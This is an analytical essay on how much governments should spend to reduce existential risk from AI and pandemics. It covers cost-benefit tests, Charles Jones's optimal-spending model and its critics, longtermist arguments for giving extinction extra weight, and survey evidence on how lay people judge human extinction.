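Shulman and Thornley's program could pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if its AI measures were useless. Pandemic defenses make up 94% of its itemized costs, and the case for them is strong even without considering AI or any unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate. If the defenses lowered the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8%, they would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than they cost.

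The same assumptions can be used to test the AI part separately. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so spending $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points (0.1 × 10 ÷ 646), or 1 in 65,000. A cut of this size would save about 2,800 American lives in expectation, fewer than die on American roads in four weeks.

How demanding this is depends on how large the AI risk is to begin with.

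| Chance that AI causes a global catastrophe this decade | Share of the risk that $10 billion must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 15% |
| 0.001% | More than all of it |

Ord's estimate of 10% for the century is about 1% per decade, which is in the top row of the table. Someone who thought the risk was a hundred times smaller could still support the spending, but only if they expected it to remove about a sixth of that risk, which is a lot to expect from research funding. If the risk is below about 0.0015% per decade, the spending fails the cost-benefit test even if it eliminates the risk entirely.

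More recent official values make the test easier to pass. With the Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, and a 3% discount rate, spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 190,000. The existing American program, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would cost far less, at $10 million a year or $100 million over a decade. Even on Shulman and Thornley's harsher assumptions, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 6.5 million. Anyone who thinks the center isn't worth its budget on these grounds would have to believe that the risk is negligible or that the center's tests do almost nothing to reduce it.

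### Jones and the comparison with COVID-19

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tried to find the best amount to spend rather than test a program with a fixed cost. Jones begins with the pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, largely by going out and doing business less. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

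The difficulty is that nobody chose the 4% by weighing costs against benefits. It resulted from millions of frightened people staying at home and from hurried government orders. Jones concedes there is "little sense" that it was the right amount. In a talk recorded in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), he raised the possibility that "maybe we overdid it" and answered that 4% was probably too little. He, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had estimated in 2020 that Americans would be willing to pay 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic entirely, assuming a death rate of 0.44%.

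That answer is incomplete. The 28% is what people would pay to prevent all the deaths, but giving up the 4% prevented only some of them, and the 0.3% covers people who died despite the precautions. To judge whether the sacrifice was worthwhile, we would need to know how many more people would have died without it. The comparison does show that a rich country can give up a few percent of its income to avoid a danger to life, at least for a short time and when people can see the danger.

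Jones gives a second, simpler calculation that doesn't use the pandemic. With a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next twenty years, people could pay that sum in yearly installments of about 5% of GDP. But this is what they would pay to remove the whole risk, which no one can offer them. Jones built his model to find out how much they should spend when spending removes only part of it.

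### How the model works

In Jones's model, a typical person has income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. One period lasts *T* years, ten in the baseline, and at its end AI either causes human extinction or does not. The probability of extinction is *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to make the following sum as large as possible:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

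Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming *c* now, *V* is the satisfaction from the rest of life if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and *β* discounts the future by about 1% a year. Spending on safety lowers the first term and raises the second. Spending is at its best level when one more dollar would do equal good in either use. In symbols, *u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*, where ′ means the effect of a small increase.

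Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*) × *c* turns this into a condition on *s*, the share of income that goes to safety:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is *δ*(*x*), the chance of extinction that remains at the chosen level of spending. The value of life is *β* × *V* ÷ (*u*′(*c*) × *c*), which expresses the rest of a person's life as a number of years of consumption. Dividing a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000 gives about 180. Jones cautiously guesses 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk. Multiplying the three terms gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so safety should get about 1.8% of income.

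Effectiveness would not really stay the same at every level of spending, since the easiest measures come first. Jones therefore assumes a particular curve for the risk:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*) × *δ*₀ + *φ* × *δ*₀ × e^(−*αNx*)

With no spending, the risk is *δ*₀. Unlimited spending would reduce it to (1 − *φ*) × *δ*₀, the part that money can't remove. *N* is the number of people who contribute, and *α* measures how quickly their money reduces the removable part. To make *α* something people can judge, Jones derives it from *ξ*, the share of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate, using *αN* = −*T* × ln(1 − *ξ*).

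| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *δ*₀ | Risk of extinction without any spending on safety | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| *φ* | Share of that risk that money could remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| *ξ* | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| *V* ÷ *u*′(*y*) | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
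| *T* | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| *θ* | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 2 | Fixed |
| *β* | Discount factor for the whole period | 0.99^*T* | Fixed |

*θ* comes from the formula for satisfaction, *u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*θ*) ÷ (1 − *θ*), where *ū* sets how good it is to be alive at all. When *θ* is 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the benefit of another dollar to a quarter. This keeps optimal spending well below 100% of income, because each further cut in consumption reduces satisfaction more than the last.

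### How much spending the model supports

With Jones's baseline values, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This removes two-thirds of the risk that spending can remove, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changed one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
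| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
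| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Better technology can raise or lower the optimal budget. The budget rises if measures go from useless to fairly good, but falls if they become so good that a smaller sum removes most of the removable risk. Only the last row gives weight to people not yet born.

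All of these results are far above the 1.8% from the cautious guesses. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the gap between the rough calculation, about $1,000 per person, and the baseline, 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. Most of the difference comes from effectiveness. The rough calculation uses 0.01, while Jones's curve implies 0.275 at the baseline optimum. The data don't support either value over the other.

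Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain value at random from its range. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the odds that spending on AI safety is worthwhile. A skeptic who used a range of 0% to 0.2% for the risk would find zero spending optimal much more often.

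### When optimal spending falls to zero

Spending is worthwhile in the model only if the first dollar does more good as safety than as consumption. Setting *x* to zero shows where this stops being true. Nobody has given up any consumption yet, so *u*′(*c*) equals 1 in the model's units, and optimal spending is zero when

*αN* × *φ* × *δ*₀ × *β* × *V* < 1

In the baseline, *αN* is −10 × ln(0.5), or 6.93, and *φ* is 0.5. Jones lowers the value of life from 180 to 135 years of consumption because a 40-year-old will have 30 years left after the decade instead of 40, and discounting lowers it further, to about 122. The product 6.93 × 0.5 × 122 is about 423, so optimal spending is zero if the initial risk is below 1 in 423, or about 0.24%.

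Jones's paper uses a simpler approximation, replacing *αN* with *ξ* × *T*, which is 5, and rounding 122 to 120. The product is then 300, so the threshold is 1 in 300, or 0.33%. Optimal spending can also be zero because the available measures are weak, as when the initial risk is 1% but money can remove only a tenth of it.

Yet an AI program can still pass Shulman and Thornley's test when the risk is only 0.2%. If $10 billion of research and testing removed 1% of that risk, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 0.002 percentage points, more than the 0.0015 needed to break even. Jones's curve excludes this possibility because it ties the effect of the first dollar to the effect of spending an entire year's GDP. At a risk of 0.2%, his baseline assumptions imply that $10 billion would remove only about 0.00002 percentage points, about one-seventieth of the amount needed. Real measures vary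 much more in what they achieve per dollar than a smooth curve allows. Requiring companies to test for biological dangers might cost little and help a lot, even if nobody could find a sensible way to spend the next trillion dollars.

### A problem with the model's units

The model also seems to compare costs with benefits incorrectly. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP. But Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60% of a year's GDP. The spending would remove two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 40% of a year's GDP, so people would pay about four times what they gained.

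The likely cause is that the equations base the reduction in risk on ten years of spending, but the cost on only one year of lost consumption. The problem is easier to see in Jones's slides from August 2025, which describe the baseline as a case in which spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With a VSL of $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person.

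Counting the lost consumption in all ten years makes the cost ten times larger. The threshold then rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%, and optimal spending at the baseline risk of 1% is zero. The 15.8% figure becomes correct for an initial risk of 10% instead of 1%. A rough calculation with the same ranges gives the same result of zero for about five in six of the simulations.

This is a serious problem for the claim that a 1% risk justifies giving up a large part of GDP, but less so for people who think the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. For a 5% risk within the decade, the corrected figure is still 8.3% of GDP. The correction also doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which compares the full cost of a program with the value of the lives it would save.

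Jones has continued to defend large sums. The abstract of the published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios. An article from Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) put that at more than $310 billion a year and quoted Jones as saying he couldn't give the exact number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In talks he has preferred a smaller figure of $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP. He told the San Francisco Fed's audience that companies were spending perhaps $1 billion in total on AI safety, which would make his figure about 100 times current spending. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, his slides for a talk in May, Jones (2026) still called $100 billion easy to justify.

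The smaller figure, $100 billion a year, comes to $1 trillion over ten years. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans come to $3,300 trillion, so without discounting, the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3,300, or 0.03 percentage points. Jones's baseline curve gives a reduction of only about 0.011 points for that money, so the spending he recommends breaks even only if the first trillion dollars is about three times as effective as his baseline implies. That is a guess, though it could well be true if the government paid for the best measures first.

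### What the money would buy

Neither paper has evidence for its figure for how effective spending would be. Shulman and Thornley rely on their thought experiment, and Jones uses a baseline of 0.5 and a range that covers nearly every possible value. He told the San Francisco Fed's audience that how much another billion dollars would reduce the probability is "a tricky question", and in his 2026 slides he calls the simple VSL calculation incomplete because it leaves this out.

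Some readers thought that large budgets might do harm. In the comments on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper (an OOM is a factor of ten), one person noted that many people who work on AI safety accuse others in the field of making the danger worse. This commenter feared that a sudden $100 billion a year would leave the world less safe than spending nothing. That is possible, since some safety research also helps companies build more capable systems. A cost-benefit analysis has to subtract any such harm from its estimate of how much a program lowers the risk. The worry applies less to $10 million for a testing center than to a budget thousands of times larger that officials would have to spend in a hurry.

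Lashkari made a related objection to the comparison with COVID-19. People knew what they were giving up during the pandemic and could count the deaths, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies develop it, so Lashkari doubted that the model could treat safety spending and the pace of development as separate choices. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, went further, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. If Gans is right, making AI safer would mainly mean giving up its benefits or waiting for them, and that loss doesn't appear in a budget.

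Gans's claim is too strong for AI risk as a whole, because vaccines and better detection of pathogens would reduce the danger from misuse without slowing AI. The claim is more plausible for loss of control, where researchers may need time more than money. Jones's favorite policy, a tax on the chips that companies use to train AI models, would provide both, since it would slow development somewhat and pay for safety research.

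Lashkari also pointed out that Jones's model has a single spending decision for the whole period, although governments can learn as they go. A government could begin with a few billion dollars a year and adjust the budget once it knew more about the danger and which measures work. This would cost little if the risk turned out to be small, but it would leave people less protected if the danger arrived before the budget had grown. In Jones's model, a shorter time until the danger means spending more each year.

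Another objection is that AI is not the best use of the money, even if the benefits exceed the costs. A commenter on the same forum post pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the VSL that Jones uses. With $10 billion, they could in principle save 2 million people. To save as many in expectation, an AI program with the same budget would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. That is about 26 times the reduction it needs to pass the American test.

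For a donor who cares equally about people everywhere, this is the more relevant comparison, and it makes AI safety a much harder choice. The comparison matters less for the US government's domestic budget, because the deaths these charities prevent are mostly in poor countries and American agencies already spend millions of dollars to save one American life. A cost-benefit test shows whether a program is better than leaving the money with taxpayers, and many programs can pass it at once.

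### What governments pay to avoid extinction

VSL figures come from data on car safety and dangerous jobs, and people might value protection from extinction differently. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) looked for evidence in what the US government pays to protect the planet from asteroids. She agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but she doubts whether the VSL predicts what a country will pay.

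She put the yearly chance of an asteroid strike that would kill all or a large part of the American population at 2.4 in a million. She guessed that NASA's work since 2015, including a 2022 test that successfully changed an asteroid's path, had halved this danger. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 12 in a million, which would save about 4,000 lives in expectation among 340 million Americans. At a generously estimated cost of $3 billion, the government paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

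This result depends heavily on how dangerous asteroids are. Chevalier's figures imply about 800 expected American deaths a year before NASA's work, because she assumes the worst impacts would kill every American. The National Research Council's long-run average implies about 4 a year. If NASA's work halved those deaths, it would save 20 American lives over ten years at a cost of $150 million each, more than ten times DOT's current VSL. So, depending on the estimate used, the asteroid budget could be evidence that the government spends too little to avoid extinction or that it spends a great deal.

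Chevalier's point about who benefits doesn't depend on these numbers. Someone who stays at home during a pandemic or buys a safer car gets much of the protection personally, and a government can give its own citizens the first vaccines. Protection from human extinction is a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. Other countries may therefore leave the cost to the United States, as most of the world does with asteroid defense. They would also be tempted to ignore costly limits on AI, because doing so could help their economies while others pay for safety. This would bring back some of the danger that the limits had removed.

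The first part of this explains why governments spend too little, but it isn't an argument against spending. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives in their cost-benefit analysis, so their program would be worth funding even if no other country contributed. They also say that if several countries shared the cost, even a $1 trillion program that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worthwhile. The second part does weaken their case, because if American restraint led other countries to take more risks, the net reduction in risk would be smaller than the United States had paid for.

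Chevalier offers two explanations for low spending on asteroid defense. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may be poor at judging very small probabilities. The second seems more likely for asteroids, since a 2023 Pew survey she cites found that 60% of Americans gave asteroid monitoring top priority among NASA's tasks, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. But Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, adds up deaths one by one, so in their calculations the last billion deaths count the same as the first billion.

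## The view that extinction deserves extra weight

Some philosophers think that counting deaths leaves out most of what would be bad about extinction, because there would be no later generations and nobody to continue what earlier ones began. If they are right, preventing extinction is worth more, perhaps enormously more, than preventing the same number of road deaths.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, the 99% war would leave about 82 million survivors. Going by deaths alone, the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as the step from the 99% war to extinction. Parfit thought most people would consider the first step greater, but he believed the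 second was "very much greater".

Parfit's reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If some people survive, almost all of human history could still lie ahead. He expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would regret the lost happiness of everyone who never lived. Others, who care little about that total and more about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret the lost achievements.

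The comparison assumes that the survivors can recover. If 82 million people on a ruined planet were certain to die out within a few generations, killing 99% would have nearly the same result as killing everyone. How much worse extinction would be depends on the survivors' chance of rebuilding, which nobody knows.

Giving extinction extra weight also changes which dangers look worst. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's prospects at 0.1%. His 10% for AI is an estimate of that kind of permanent loss. On these figures, someone who counts only the immediate deaths would rate nuclear war and AI fairly close together, while someone who cares mainly about the distant future would rate AI a hundred times higher. Shulman and Thornley expect that a government focused on the distant future would move some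 money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics.

### The size of the future

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Its best-known argument is based on multiplying the number of people who could live in the future by the change in their chance of existing.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential) by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10^16 × 10^−8, or 100 million lives. At the current rate, road crashes in the United States would take about 2,400 years to kill that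 many people. If people settled other star systems, Bostrom's estimate would rise from 10^18 to at least 10^34 years of life.

Ord, in *The Precipice*, also starts from the length of the future, which could contain millions of generations. He told Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that future people matter no less than people alive now. They can't vote on decisions that will affect them, so Ord suggests giving them official representatives, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords.

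This argument assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs. At the official discount rate of 3% a year, an endless stream of equal yearly benefits is worth only about 33 times one year's benefit, and at 7% it is worth 14 times. Under the official rules, a billion years of human life counts for little more than the next few decades. Longtermists therefore reject discounting future lives.

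The argument also depends on humanity surviving for a very long time after the present danger has passed. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad argues that people have overestimated the value of reducing existential risk. According to Riley Harris's *Summary*, Thorstad finds in *High risk, low reward* that if the risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so.

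In a simple model, every century of human life has the value *v*, and the chance of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity gets through this century's danger, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries, counting this one, so preventing extinction now saves a value of *v*/*r*. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six. If it stayed that high, humanity could expect about six centuries, and extinction would be about six times as bad as it would be if only this century counted. Bostrom's figures imply a far larger difference. For humanity to expect a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million per century.

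Ord thinks the risk of extinction will fall a long way. He told Fitch that he believes the present period is the most dangerous humanity will ever face. He may be right, since wiser institutions or settlements on other planets could make extinction much less likely. But nobody has good evidence about the dangers of the year 5000, and in this argument the value of the future depends more on those dangers than on anything that happens this century.

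### What past generations passed on

Ord also gives reasons based on the past. People alive today inherited language, mathematics, medicine and institutions from about 10,000 generations, most of which added a little to what they had received and passed it on. Ord draws on the 18th-century statesman Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. A generation that let humanity die out would break that partnership, which Ord considers an additional reason to prevent extinction. Bostrom mentions a similar duty to preserve humanity's inheritance and pass it on safely.

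Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that if everyone alive agreed to let humanity die out, they would still wrong the people who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because they would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has questioned this. Nothing that happens now can make a dead person's life go worse, so Kaczmarek and Beard have to maintain that people can wrong the dead without harming them. Also, many of those who made sacrifices were thinking of their own children or country rather than of humanity's distant future.

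Jonathan Schell, who wrote about nuclear war in the early 1980s, thought extinction would also harm the living. According to Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction*, he argued that discovering nobody would come after us would devalue our own lives, and he gave artists as an example. A novelist or a cancer researcher might well see less point in their work if there were soon to be no readers or patients. But this loss depends on knowing that the end is coming, and in a sudden catastrophe few people would have time to feel it.

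Neither kind of reason shows how much extra weight extinction deserves. Someone who feels a debt to the past can say that extinction is worse than its death toll alone suggests, but can't easily say whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad.

### Many deaths at once

People who give no thought to future generations can also give extinction extra weight, because they are averse to large disasters. Some regulators have written this aversion into their rules. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites allowed an accident that killed 10 or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that killed 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. An accident ten times as deadly had to be a hundred times as rare, so its expected death toll had to be much lower.

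One way to express this aversion is to count *N* deaths in a single event as *N*^*a*, with *a* greater than 1. The result is very sensitive to *a*. If *a* is 1.1, killing 8 billion people at once is about ten times as bad as 8 billion separate deaths. If *a* is 2, as the Dutch guidelines suggest, it is 8 billion times as bad. Nobody designed those guidelines for human extinction, and applying them to it gives an answer that few people would accept.

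The public may not share this aversion. A 2017 research review by the economists Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich found more evidence against public aversion than for it. Suppose a town of 100 people faces either the certain death of one resident or a 1% chance that everyone dies. The expected number of deaths is the same, but many people like that the gamble offers a 99% chance that nobody dies and exposes everyone to the same fate.

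A large disaster can be worse than the same number of scattered deaths because it can overwhelm hospitals, destroy governments and leave survivors without families or food. These effects support giving extra weight to a pandemic that kills a third of humanity, but they apply less to extinction, which leaves no survivors to suffer. An aversion to mass death is therefore a better reason to worry about catastrophes in general than to treat the deaths of the last people as the worst.

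### Sunstein on worst outcomes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, starts his case for extra precaution with the problem of unknown probabilities. He uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. People face risk when they know the odds, as insurers do for car crashes. They face uncertainty when they know what might happen but not how likely it is, so they can't calculate an expected value.

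One possible rule for deciding under uncertainty is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government can license a new technology, which might bring great wealth or kill millions, or delay it, which at worst slows growth. Under maximin, the government should delay, however great the possible wealth.

In a 2020 article, Sunstein called maximin a generally terrible idea for regulation because it ignores how much people give up to avoid the worst case. But he thought it might make sense when the worst outcome is catastrophic and regulators can't assign probabilities. Even then, he saw a problem with it if avoiding the danger is very costly or means losing very large gains. He also noted that a new technology may offer an unlikely "miracle", the opposite of a worst case.

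Bostrom objects that maximin has absurd implications for extinction. No policy can eliminate the risk of extinction, so every option has the same worst outcome. Maximin would then favor whatever is best if extinction is imminent, such as partying. Defenders of maximin can avoid this by considering only realistic worst cases, or those a policy can affect. But deciding which cases are realistic requires at least a rough idea of their probability, and maximin is meant for situations where probabilities are unknown.

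Sunstein's argument is most useful against people who dismiss AI risk because every estimate of it is a guess. If nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can know it is negligible, and a moderately expensive precaution may be sensible as insurance. The argument is much weaker as a reason to halt AI development, since a halt might prevent cures for major diseases.

### How lay people judge extinction

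Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad".

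Each British or American participant saw one of five versions, chosen at random. One version replaced humans with zebras, and another made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder about long-term consequences. In the last, humanity would have a very long and happy future without war, crime or depression if anyone survived. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

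| Version | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

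As Parfit guessed, most people don't think human extinction is uniquely bad, at least without prompting, though 78% of the 183 Americans in an earlier survey said it would be bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. They suggest that people might move towards Parfit's view if they thought more carefully, and participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to share it.

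The large effect of the happy future is weaker evidence for that suggestion, because it shows what people think if they accept a guarantee of universal happiness, which no one can give. The sterilization version may be more informative. Nobody is killed in it, so the main loss is the people who will never be born, yet fewer than half of the participants found extinction uniquely bad.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey in which 251 Americans ranked preventing extinction against seven other priorities for society. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transportation (seventh) and car crashes (eighth).

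Participants ranked preventing extinction low even though they did not think extinction was very unlikely. The median American put its chance this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant in a separate sample put it at 15%. But when Coleman and colleagues asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become society's top priority, the median answers were 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese participants. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a city of one million people. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't make them prioritize extinction more over other problems. Neither did a short course in expected value, which was tested on another group.

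Survey answers depend a lot on the question. When asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and the median participant wanted 11% of global income spent on it. Participants don't have to pay for what they choose in a survey, so these answers are poor evidence of how much they would accept paying. They do suggest that many people would support spending much more than governments do now.

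### Whether the longtermist argument justifies too much

Shulman and Thornley don't think governments should use the longtermist argument to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives and the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, giving up the whole world's output for a year, roughly $120 trillion, would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about one in a billion.

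Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it took the argument literally. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even a very small risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilization. To pay for such projects, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of new medicines.

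Voters would reject such a program, and Shulman and Thornley call it "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it. They also think it would be wrong to impose it. They believe giving it up would sacrifice little, because the measures that reduce existential risk most, such as AI safety research and early detection of new pathogens, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

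They add that each further measure tends to achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity's future, for a total risk of 1%. Making research safer, so that the chance of an outbreak halves, removes 0.5 percentage points. If a detection system has already halved the chance that an outbreak destroys humanity's future, the same safety improvement removes only 0.25 points. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that the extra spending would achieve almost nothing, because that depends on how good the best measures turn out to be.

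Shulman and Thornley posted the paper in March 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as possible. Ord replied in the comments that he sympathized with much of it but rejected the claim that longtermism goes too far. He argued that longtermists can believe future people matter equally and still accept limits on what a government may demand of the living, just as people can believe that everyone matters equally, whatever their race or country, without having to support ruining one nation to help the rest. Ord knew of no serious longtermist proposal that went too far. He himself proposed increasing world spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than 0.001% of world output, and perhaps to 1% in the long run.

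He also thought cost-benefit analysis might not go far enough, especially outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and he estimated that its government values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure. The program would bring Britain about one twenty-fifth of the benefit for the same cost. He saw nothing undemocratic in leaders acting on moral grounds before the public is convinced, as some did in ending slavery.

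Shulman and Thornley's side answered that they were objecting to the argument from the enormous number of future lives. They agreed that other longtermist arguments, such as those that appeal to the past, don't demand extreme sacrifice, but said an official can't use them to work out how much a $1 billion project must reduce the risk to be worth funding. They objected to governments spending far more than citizens are willing to pay, but not to people campaigning for future generations. Several smaller countries could share the cost, though Ord noted that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

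Shulman and Thornley would instead count altruistic willingness to pay, their term for what people would pay for things that don't benefit them personally. US agencies have sometimes counted this. The Justice Department, for example, considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay for a rule on wheelchair access. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to benefit humanity's distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley would spend this money on refuges, which would save few people now but might let survivors rebuild civilization. They think longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but should not press governments to spend more than the public supports.

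This gives officials a usable limit, but it makes the weight of extinction depend on public opinion, which the surveys show can change after a few sentences of explanation. It also gives future people no say, so their interests count only as far as living people care about them. Ord regards that as a gap in democracy, while Shulman and Thornley accept it because a policy can't protect anyone if voters reject it at the next election.

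### If creating more people has no value

Many people reject the premise that adding happy people makes the world better, on the grounds that someone who is never born doesn't miss anything. Ord agreed as a younger man and took comfort in the idea that extinction might not be bad at all, according to The New York Review of Books. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

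One difficulty for the neutral view is that nearly everyone thinks it would be bad to create a child who will only suffer, and it is hard to explain why future misery counts against having a child if future happiness counts for nothing. Parfit also pointed out that a major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it will have changed who exists. If a reckless energy policy causes a disaster centuries later, its victims would never have been born under a safer policy, so the reckless policy was not worse for them. Most people still think it was wrong. But someone can accept that future people's welfare matters if they exist and still deny that there is any reason to make sure they exist.

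If the neutral view is right, Bostrom's 10^16 lives no longer count as a reason to prevent extinction, and the claim that a minute reduction in risk is worth millions of lives loses its support. The reasons based on past sacrifices and the meaning of present lives remain, as does the view of Parfit's second group, who value future achievements in science and art rather than the number of happy lives. Sunstein's argument is also unaffected, because a worst case that kills everyone now alive is bad enough to support it. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case loses only about a fifth of its benefits, the share that goes to people not yet born.

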